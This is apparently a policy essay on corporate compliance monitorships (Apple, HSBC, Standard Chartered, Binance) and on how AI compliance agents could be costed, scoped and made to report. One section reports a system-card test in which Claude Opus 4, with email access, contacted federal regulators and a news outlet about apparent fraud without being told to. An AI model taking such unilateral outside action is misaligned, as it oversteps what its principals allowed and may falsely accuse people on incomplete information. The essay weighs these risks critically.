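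In December Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship, and it later asked her to disqualify Bromwich. Apple argued that hourly pay gave him a reason to prolong his work, that it could never recover the fees, and that his requests interfered with its business. Cote refused both requests in January 2014. By then Apple had allowed Bromwich 13 hours of interviews with 11 people, seven of them lawyers, and given him 303 pages of documents. Cote did not see how so little access could do irreparable harm. She noted that "for obvious reasons" Apple had not tried to show his fees would be a material expense. She sent the fee dispute to a magistrate judge for mediation and told Apple to bring its outside lawyers' rates for comparison. The mediation produced a rate of $1,000 an hour.

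Apple had more success limiting the scope of the monitoring. In February 2014 an appeals panel left Bromwich in place but adopted a narrow reading of his job that the Justice Department had already conceded. He could assess whether Apple's compliance program was appropriate and how Apple explained it to employees, but not investigate whether those employees were obeying antitrust law.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015) upheld Cote's refusal to disqualify Bromwich, but the judges were uneasy about his pay. Bromwich had negotiated it with Apple's opponents, and any complaint from Apple threatened the income of someone acting for the court. The judges called this "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances." Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the result but put much of the blame on Apple. The order gave Apple ten days to object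 to anything Bromwich did, yet Apple "largely sat on its hands" and took the 90-day question to Cote only when the 90 days were nearly over.

The monitorship ended in October 2015. Bromwich's four reports reflected difficulties at every stage, according to an order from Cote's court, the Southern District of New York (2015). In a joint letter with Apple, the Justice Department (2015) and the states declined to seek an extension. They thought Bromwich had achieved the monitorship's basic purpose, but they wrote that Apple had "never embraced a cooperative working relationship" with him, as Fortune (2015) reported. Cote nevertheless credited the monitorship and her order with a complete overhaul of Apple's antitrust compliance program.

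Apple could easily have afforded any of these rates for Bromwich. The fee seems to have mattered mainly because it gave Apple a reason to be suspicious of every interview request, and lowering the rate did not repair the relationship.

### The 2025 budget rules

Galeotti's May 2025 memorandum for the Justice Department addresses several of these problems. It requires a monitor's costs to be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime, the company's profits, and its present size and risk. Each settlement must cap the monitor's hourly rates. With the first work plan, the monitor must submit a budget for the whole monitorship that states how many people will work on it and for how many hours. Prosecutors must approve an updated estimate before each phase, and the monitor cannot collect more without their written permission.

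In 2009, two companies told the GAO that they wanted cost estimates at the start of a monitorship. Regular meetings with the monitor and prosecutors give companies a place to complain, and Galeotti describes them as a way to limit "monitor overreach". He adds that prosecutors should not automatically assume that a company that objects to a monitor's proposal is failing to take compliance seriously.

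A budget can also block a useful inquiry. If the device maker's monitor finds a suspicious payment in a fourth country, prosecutors have to approve the extra money, and their policy is to keep the burden on the company low. The budget covers only the monitor's costs, so a plan that looks cheap could still take thousands of hours of employees' time.

### The monitorships that ended early

The department had started to end monitorships before the memorandum came out. On March 19, 2025, prosecutors ended one at the commodities company Glencore. The Justice Department's *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (2025) says only that prosecutors had assessed the facts and circumstances. Glencore paid a combined $142 million for two monitors in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025). That is about $71 million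 each, well above the $30 million to $50 million that Gallo and colleagues estimated for an average monitorship.

Prosecutors later agreed to end the monitoring of a NatWest subsidiary and the shipbuilder Austal USA after both accepted stricter reporting duties, according to CryptoRank. Guidepost Solutions' *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships* also lists the waste company Stericycle, but this looks doubtful because Stericycle's monitor had a two-year term and certified the company's compliance program in May 2024 (Willkie, 2025).

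The Justice Department kept other monitors in place at TD Bank and at the military housing company Balfour Beatty Communities, where it extended the monitorship until June 2026 to allow more testing of the company's controls, according to iTiger's *Binance Nears Agreement to Exit US Justice Department Compliance Oversight*.

The crypto exchange Binance agreed in 2023 to two monitors, one for the Justice Department and one for FinCEN. By September 2025 it was negotiating to drop the Justice Department monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). Several outlets later reported that Binance had fired internal investigators who warned executives that more than $1 billion had flowed to wallets linked to Iran. Binance says the firings were unrelated to those findings. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) was still asking whether the monitorship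 was on pause, and Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the acting attorney general about Binance's controls.

A company that reports on itself instead of hosting a monitor saves the monitor's fees, but prosecutors then have to rely on employees the company can fire. An AI compliance agent run by the firm would have the same weakness.

### What software makes cheaper

An AI compliance agent would save the most on reading. Suppose the device maker has a million records a year, each about 1,000 tokens long. Schnabl and colleagues paid 12 cents per 100,000 tokens to run a small model on an ordinary graphics processor. At that rate, reading all the records would cost about $1,200. A stronger model would cost more, but a person who spent one minute on each record would need almost 17,000 hours.

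The company would still have to connect the agent to its systems. The company's payment records might be in one database, its distributor contracts in scanned files in four languages, and its commission records in spreadsheets on a sales manager's laptop. Someone has to match each distributor's name across all of them and repair the links whenever a system changes. Engineers also have to control who can reach the combined data, which would be more attractive to a thief than any one source.

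Much of this expense comes at the start, so it is easier to justify for a permanent agent than for one that leaves after a two-year settlement. It is also a greater burden for small companies, because connecting a payment system costs about the same whether it handles a thousand payments or a million.

### Ten thousand false flags

After setup, much of the cost is likely to come from reviewing flags. Suppose 100 of the device maker's million records show real violations, and the agent detects 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean records. It raises 90 correct flags and 9,999 false positives, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a reviewer who costs $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each flag, the review takes about 2,500 hours and costs about $252,000.

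The result depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, as the table shows with everything else held constant.

| False-positive rate | False positives | Cost of review | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | $1,252,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | $252,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $27,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | $4,750 | 47% |

Finding all 100 violations instead of 90 would add only $250 to the cost of review, although investigating them properly would cost more. But an agent that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more violations. Suppose cutting the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowered detection from 90 percent to 60 percent. The company would save about $226,000 and miss 30 more violations, or one for every $7,500 saved. That might be a reasonable trade for late expense forms but a terrible one for bribes.

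The cost per violation found also depends on how common violations are. At an honest company with ten violations in a million records, the review would cost nearly as much but find only nine, raising the cost per violation found from about $2,800 to about $28,000. Agents therefore look like better value at companies that have already broken the law than as a requirement for a whole industry.

The quality of alerts at banks can vary widely. Just above Bank of America's threshold, about 34 percent of the sampled alert groups deserved a report. For the device maker's agent to be right that often, it could wrongly flag only about one clean record in 5,700. The bank could reach that rate more easily because its software had already grouped and scored the alerts, and because a bank has to report a transaction that is merely suspicious. At the other extreme, human review of the three million alerts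 in Axelsen and colleagues' prototype would have cost $75 million, at the same 15 minutes per alert and $100 an hour.

A second AI agent could do the first review, as in that prototype. If it dismissed 95 percent of the device maker's false positives, but also 10 percent of the real violations among the flags, people would have to read only 581 flags, which would cost about $14,500. The two agents together would miss 19 of the 100 violations, and the company would know that only if it re-checked a sample of the dismissed flags.

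Even without a second agent, the cost is $252,000 a year, much less than that of a human monitor. If an agent's reading let the device maker's monitor use six people instead of ten, the company would save $288,000 a month. An agent could therefore save money even with thousands of false positives, as long as it keeps reading the same million records.

### Whether cheap monitoring would end the disputes

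The agent probably wouldn't be limited to a million records. Suppose prosecutors ask the device maker to add its employees' email, which comes to 50 million messages a year. The agent could read them for about $60,000 at the small model's price. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would raise 500,000 false flags, which would cost $12.5 million to review. Prosecutors would find the request easy to make because the price they see, for the reading, is low, while the company would pay for the review, as Zimmer had to pay for Ashcroft's work as monitor.

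High fees currently discourage this kind of expansion, because a monitor who wants to read more has to justify more hours. Galeotti's budgets strengthen that limit, but a dollar budget for the monitor would hardly restrain software that reads a message for a tenth of a cent.

Apple's case also suggests that companies would resist a wider scope even if it cost nothing. An agent that searched executives' email for signs of price fixing would have been far cheaper than Bromwich, but it would have investigated whether employees were obeying the law, which the appeals panel said he could not do. Apple would presumably have fought it at least as hard.

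With a jointly agreed agent, the company could refuse to add its email to the agent's scope, so most arguments over scope would happen before the settlement. With a regulator-run agent, only the law and the regulator's restraint would limit the scope. A firm-run agent would cause few disputes over scope, because the company could keep it as narrow as it liked.

A settlement that uses an agent should probably budget for the hours people spend reviewing its flags as well as the vendor's fee. If the review needs more hours than that, the company should have to tell the prosecutors, who could then allow more hours, drop a data source or accept a higher threshold for flagging. Otherwise the company might quietly raise the threshold itself.

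The ten-day rule for objections, which Apple neglected, would also need to change, because an agent could read every disputed message before the ten days were up. While a named judge or official decided, the company could preserve the disputed records and the agent could keep checking everything else.

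## Who sees the findings and who acts on them

Even a monitor with a generous budget and a wide scope achieves little if nobody responds to the findings. The public usually can't tell whether anyone has, because monitors' reports are almost always secret. The longest fight over this secrecy concerns a January 2015 report by the monitor of the British bank HSBC.

### The HSBC report

HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement in December 2012, after drug traffickers laundered about $881 million through its American bank. It forfeited $1.256 billion and accepted a monitor, Michael Cherkasky, who also reported to the Federal Reserve and Britain's financial regulator. His reports were to stay confidential unless the Justice Department chose to disclose them or the law required it.

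Cherkasky's report, with its appendices on six countries, ran to more than 1,000 pages. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a six-page summary that prosecutors filed in court. Cherkasky believed HSBC was acting in good faith but had moved too slowly on its culture and compliance technology. Some senior managers had pushed back against internal auditors, which made one final audit report more favorable than it would otherwise have been. HSBC's leaders responded by trying to reassign the people responsible and cut their bonuses.

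Even this summary was public only because the judge, John Gleeson, had ordered prosecutors to file quarterly updates. In November 2015 Hubert Dean Moore Jr., who had filed a complaint against HSBC with a consumer regulator, wrote to Gleeson suggesting that the full report might be relevant to it. Gleeson treated the letter as a request for release.

Two months later Gleeson (2016), in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A*, ordered the release of most of the main report and the appendix on the United States. HSBC and the government had argued that employees would stop talking to the monitor. Gleeson replied that he could remove employees' names, and that the monitor's team had interviewed over 300 people for the American review alone. He answered the objection that criminals could use the report as a "road map" by saying that much of it was too general to help them and that he would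 remove the parts that could. He gave little weight to the concern that regulators might refuse to share monitors with prosecutors in future.

Gleeson kept the other five country appendices sealed because he accepted one argument for secrecy, that foreign regulators had let Cherkasky see confidential material on his promise to protect it. Cherkasky wanted the whole report kept secret, but he conceded that releasing a redacted version need not harm his work.

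In *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), the Second Circuit reversed the order without deciding whether publication would do any harm. The public has a presumptive right to see a document filed in court only if it helps the judge do a judge's job. The court held that supervising a deferred prosecution agreement is not part of that job unless there is some sign of impropriety, and slow progress at HSBC was not one. *Brief for Amicus Curiae Professor Brandon L. Garrett in Support of Appellee* (2016) had argued for a larger role for judges.

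The journalist Jason Leopold and his employer, BuzzFeed, then requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts bank examination reports. An appeals court sent their case back to the trial court because the Justice Department had not shown how releasing each part of the report would cause harm (Rogers, 2024).

In *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the redacted report and let the department withhold all of it, though he doubted most of the department's reasons. He thought further redactions could keep useful details from criminals, and he saw no explanation of why faults from 2015 would still damage confidence in HSBC. He also doubted that publicity would make banks much less cooperative, since HSBC had agreed to cooperate fully or face prosecution. The argument that justified withholding the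 whole report was again that foreign regulators might share less with future monitors.

Leopold and BuzzFeed have appealed. The Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce support the department. Their *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) predicts that disclosure would lead banks and their examiners to avoid difficult conversations and written records, but these groups' members would prefer secrecy. The promise to foreign regulators is a better reason for secrecy, but it would not apply to a company whose monitor never needed their help. The exemption for bank examinations would not cover the device maker either, although a separate one protects trade secrets.

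### Publishing outcomes

*Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, by Veronica Root Martinez (writing as Root), describes the usual disagreement over whether to publish these reports. Supporters want an extra check on companies' reforms, while opponents think employees speak more frankly in private. Her later article in the Harvard Law Review proposes public reporting of what monitorships achieve, according to Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023). In 2026 she wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that monitorships need clearer standards and meaningful measures of whether behavior has changed.

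A report on outcomes could avoid much of the dispute over HSBC. The device maker's report might state that the monitor made 40 recommendations and the company carried out 34, and that payments above the contract rate fell from 8 percent of a random sample to 1 percent. It could add that prosecutors extended the monitorship by six months because of the six unfinished recommendations. None of this would identify an employee or reveal a product plan. Companies would favor measures that are easy to meet, so prosecutors should choose the measures before the monitor starts work.

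### A finding that cost $300 million

New York's financial regulator, NYDFS, had its own monitor at Standard Chartered under the 2012 settlement over Iranian payments. The monitor was to examine the New York branch's anti-money-laundering controls, including software that searched completed payments for suspicious patterns. Standard Chartered's *New York State Department of Financial Services’ Consent Order* states that this software was separate from the bank's sanctions screening.

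The branch had a rulebook describing the patterns its software was supposed to detect. The monitor tried to test the software on old data by following the rulebook, but the rulebook did not match most of the patterns in use. Some of those patterns also contained errors or were incomplete. As a result, the software had missed many potentially risky transactions, a significant number of them from Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The bank had not noticed because it had tested the software too little, both before and after installing it.

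In August 2014 NYDFS fined the bank $300 million and kept the monitor there for two more years (NYDFS 2014). The branch also had to stop processing dollar payments for high-risk small businesses in Hong Kong until the monitor was satisfied with the software. The bank lost business every month the repairs were delayed, which gave its managers a reason to finish them.

The monitor missed some violations. NYDFS (2019) penalized the bank again for sanctions violations as late as 2014, and blamed them partly on weak oversight of employees in Dubai.

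At HSBC, the monitor's criticism led to some internal discipline but no new penalty from prosecutors, and suspicious money kept moving through the bank. ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*, based partly on leaked reports that banks had sent to FinCEN, describes a Ponzi scheme called WCM with accounts in Hong Kong. HSBC's compliance staff filed at least three reports about WCM between October 2013 and March 2014. WCM still withdrew more than $7 million from HSBC within a week of an American court order to freeze its accounts.

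The agreement expired in December 2017, and prosecutors moved to dismiss the charges. HSBC said in *Expiration of 2012 Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2017) that it had "lived up to all of its commitments". Weissman (2017) wrote in Public Citizen's *A Travesty of Justice* that the threat hanging over HSBC had "turned out to be made of foam". A report of suspicious activity does not prove a crime, and a much improved bank could still handle some dirty money. But Cherkasky's reports are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether prosecutors had good reason to be satisfied.

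### Why prosecutors rarely declare a breach

HSBC's agreement let prosecutors decide "in [their] sole discretion" whether the bank had committed a new federal crime, given them false information or otherwise broken the agreement. Pooler (2017), in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.*, agreed with the other appeals judges but objected that such terms let the prosecution act as "prosecutor, jury, and judge".

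Prosecutors seldom use this power. Claypool found only seven punished breaches in 535 agreements, and even Boeing's declared breach did not end in a conviction. One reason is the fear, which Pooler shares, that an indictment alone can destroy a company. Foreign governments may also object. A 2016 report for the House Financial Services Committee found that the British regulator's involvement appeared to have influenced the original decision not to prosecute HSBC. Prosecutors who would not risk charging a bank for laundering drug money are unlikely to charge it later for fixing its software too slowly. By declaring a breach, they would also be admitting that their own settlement had failed.

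NYDFS had more options, since it could fine a bank or suspend one line of business without threatening the whole institution. Under its 2014 order, if NYDFS believed the bank was in breach, the bank had ten business days to show that there was no breach, or that the breach was minor or had been cured. Failure to do so would count as evidence against the bank.

Settlements that use an AI compliance agent could include similar smaller penalties. The device maker might pay a fine for each day it leaves a flag unanswered and have to accept a human investigator in any country with three confirmed bribes. Prosecutors would revive the original charge only for something as serious as feeding the agent false records. These terms would make it harder for either side to ignore a finding, though someone would still have to confirm the bribes.

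Pooler wanted Congress to give judges a role as well. A 2014 House bill would have required public guidelines for these agreements, court approval and quarterly progress reports to the court, but it never became law. Under the appeals court's ruling, a judge could still step in if, for example, a whistleblower wrote to the court about misconduct in carrying out an agreement. An AI agent that reported only to the company and the prosecutors would not give the judge such evidence.

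### Where an agent should send its findings

A firm-run agent usually reports to the head of compliance, who can ignore it. The device maker's agent could instead send each flag to the company and the prosecutors at the same time, with the prosecutors' copy locked for ten business days while the company investigates and replies. If the company didn't reply by then, the copy would unlock automatically. Prosecutors would also open a random sample of the flags the company had dismissed. Flags about senior managers would go to the prosecutors unlocked, as human monitors' findings about senior managers already do.

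The agent should be more certain before it formally accuses someone than before it asks an official to check a flag. Suppose a check takes an hour and costs $100, and catching a bribe early is worth $10,000. The check is worthwhile if the flag has at least a 1 percent chance of being right. Now suppose the report formally accuses a sales manager, and a false accusation does $5,000 worth of harm. The chance then has to be at least 34 percent, the point at which the expected benefit of $3,400 covers the $100 check and the $3,300 of expected harm.

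This favors two thresholds. A finding that met the lower one would go to a reviewer, who would look at the payment without knowing the manager's name. It would meet the higher one, and become an accusation, only if the reviewer thought it likely enough to be true. The reviewer might start approving everything the agent flagged, so the parties should occasionally insert flags they know to be wrong and see whether the reviewer rejects them.

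Accused employees also need a way to respond. Rinberg's auditor in a box gives the right of appeal to the company, but the sales manager's interests may differ from the company's. The manager might want to show that a director ordered the payment, which the company would rather not hear. Employees should therefore be able to see the record and the reason for the flag, and to reply to someone outside their own chain of command. If the agent missed a document that explained the payment, the parties could run the check again with it included.

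Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Bank of America's uninvestigated alerts expired after 13 months, but the general time limit for federal prosecutions is five years, so deleting flags that early could destroy evidence that prosecutors still needed. Keeping old suspicions on file, however, could count against employees for years after someone had cleared them. The company could delete the names from dismissed flags after a year and keep the payment records, the agent's instructions and the decisions until the time limit had passed. An outside party should hold a copy, because a company facing a lawsuit would have a reason to destroy its own.

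### One bit or a full report

Suppose the device maker's agent releases only a yes or no for each distributor. Many of the yes answers may be false positives, so a regulator could reasonably respond to a yes by asking for the contract and payment records, but not by imposing a fine.

A single bit could have shown NYDFS that Standard Chartered's rulebook and software did not match, which would have been enough to start an inquiry. It would not have shown that many of the missed transactions came from Hong Kong and the Emirates, a detail that helped NYDFS restrict particular customers without stopping all of the bank's dollar business. A narrative report can also show whether managers knew about a problem and what they did next, which matters when choosing between a warning and a penalty.

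But the HSBC report had more than 1,000 pages and led to no new penalty. A long report takes time to read and leaves room to argue over what it means, and a company can soften the wording. Such a report also contains the confidential details that courts have cited as grounds for secrecy. A yes-or-no answer contains hardly any of those details, so the parties could publish it every week. If the device maker's answer stayed yes for six months, the public could at least ask prosecutors what they were doing about it.

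A short form would often be better than either. For each confirmed finding, it could give the type of violation, the country, a range for the amount, whether a senior manager had approved the violation and whether the company had fixed it. If each of these five fields had at most eight possible answers, the form would reveal at most 15 bits of information per finding. A regulator could use it to decide where to send an investigator, who would write the narrative.

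### When a model contacts the authorities on its own

An AI agent might also report to someone its instructions never mentioned. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes how the company tested the model, includes such a case. In one test, the model worked as an assistant with email access at an imaginary drug company and found apparent evidence of fraud in a clinical trial. Its instructions told it to act boldly and follow its conscience, but did not mention contacting the authorities. The model emailed federal regulators and copied in a news organization.

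Anthropic noted that earlier models had done similar things less readily, and warned that a model might do this based on incomplete or misleading information. Because the instructions encouraged bold action, the test does not show how often a model in ordinary use would report its employer. But it does show that a model with email and access to a company's records may report the company, even if the company never intended it to.

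There is a case for letting a firm-run compliance agent report fraud outside the firm. Human whistleblowers risk their jobs, and the agent may otherwise be able to report a dangerous fraud only to the managers who committed it. If the fraud could kill patients, stopping it might justify the risk of a false alarm.

But an agent sees only the files it can open, and it may not know that the company's lawyers are already investigating or that the files belong to a training exercise. A rival could also plant fake evidence to provoke a report to regulators. Errors would multiply because the same model may work at thousands of companies. If 10,000 companies used it and it wrongly accused one in a hundred each year, regulators would receive 100 false accusations of serious crime a year, each with confidential files attached. Companies that feared this would probably give their agents less access,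 so the agents would detect less misconduct.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude described how the company wanted its models to behave. It said that a model might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission after trying other options. But it told Claude to basically rule this out for now, because the model's judgment was not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society had made no arrangements for such reports.

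An AI compliance agent with an agreed route to an outside authority would have much less need to decide for itself whom to tell. The device maker's settlement could name a prosecutor to receive any evidence of danger to patients, and block the agent from emailing anyone else. A company that runs its own agent could name an independent director instead, though this is a weaker safeguard if the whole board is involved in the wrongdoing.

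### Lawyers' emails and employees' privacy

Attorney-client privilege, as the Supreme Court applied it to companies in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), protects what employees tell the company's lawyers to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The device maker could not hide a payment by describing it to a lawyer, but it could withhold the email in which an employee asked the lawyer whether the payment was legal. An agent that read all email would read such messages too, and the company might lose the privilege if the agent passed them to prosecutors.

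If a filter removed every message sent to or from a lawyer, employees would soon learn to copy a lawyer on anything embarrassing. In its antitrust case over Google's search engine, the Justice Department accused the company of teaching its staff to do this. An outside lawyer with no other role in the matter could check a sample of the messages the filter removed.

Employees have privacy interests too, because their work email can contain medical news, complaints about managers and plans to join a union. European data protection law generally forbids decisions that seriously affect a person and rest only on automated processing, so the device maker could not normally dismiss a sales manager in Germany just because the agent had flagged them. Gleeson's solution of removing names would help when findings leave the company, but someone inside would still know whom the agent had flagged.

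### Whether staff stop writing things down

Some evidence suggests that people leave fewer records when they expect outsiders to read them. In his 2024 ruling against Google in the search case, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company had gone "to avoid creating a paper trail". In 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid the SEC $125 million and admitted that its employees had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, which the firm did not preserve. Brokerages are legally required to keep and supervise such messages.

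Neither case involved an AI agent, and JPMorgan's employees may have just found WhatsApp convenient. But both companies failed to keep records despite strong legal reasons to keep them. An agent that read every message the same day would give staff a more immediate reason for caution than a report that might become public years later. Honest employees might also stop putting safety concerns in writing, and the company would lose its best warning of trouble.

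The risk is much smaller if the agent reads only records the business cannot do without. The device maker's managers can discuss a bribe in a corridor, but the finance department still has to record the payment somehow. Email should probably stay outside the agent's scope until a payment gives a human investigator a reason to look at particular messages. A regulator could also compare the volume of messages before and after an agent started work, since a sudden drop would suggest conversations had moved elsewhere.

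### More reports than anyone can read

FinCEN received more than two million reports of suspicious activity in 2019, more than its staff could read, according to ICIJ. Banks can meet an important legal duty by filing a report, and they don't necessarily have to close the account involved. Alexis Grullon, who investigated suspicious payments for HSBC in New York, recalled wondering why he was filing reports when "nothing is actually being done".

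Reading two million reports at 15 minutes each would take about 280 officials a full year. If a regulator required agents at 1,000 companies like the device maker, each raising about 10,000 flags a year, it would need roughly 1,400 officials just to read the flags, without investigating any of them. A company with something to hide might even welcome that volume, because it could report everything and rely on nobody noticing the misconduct.

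The regulator could use an AI system to sort the flags, but that system would also make mistakes, and a company could learn which flags the system tended to rank low. It would be simpler to let each agent send only its 100 most serious flags every quarter. About 56 officials could read the resulting 400,000 flags a year. A company with 500 bribes would benefit from the limit, so the regulator should raise it for any company where most of the first 100 flags turned out to be right.
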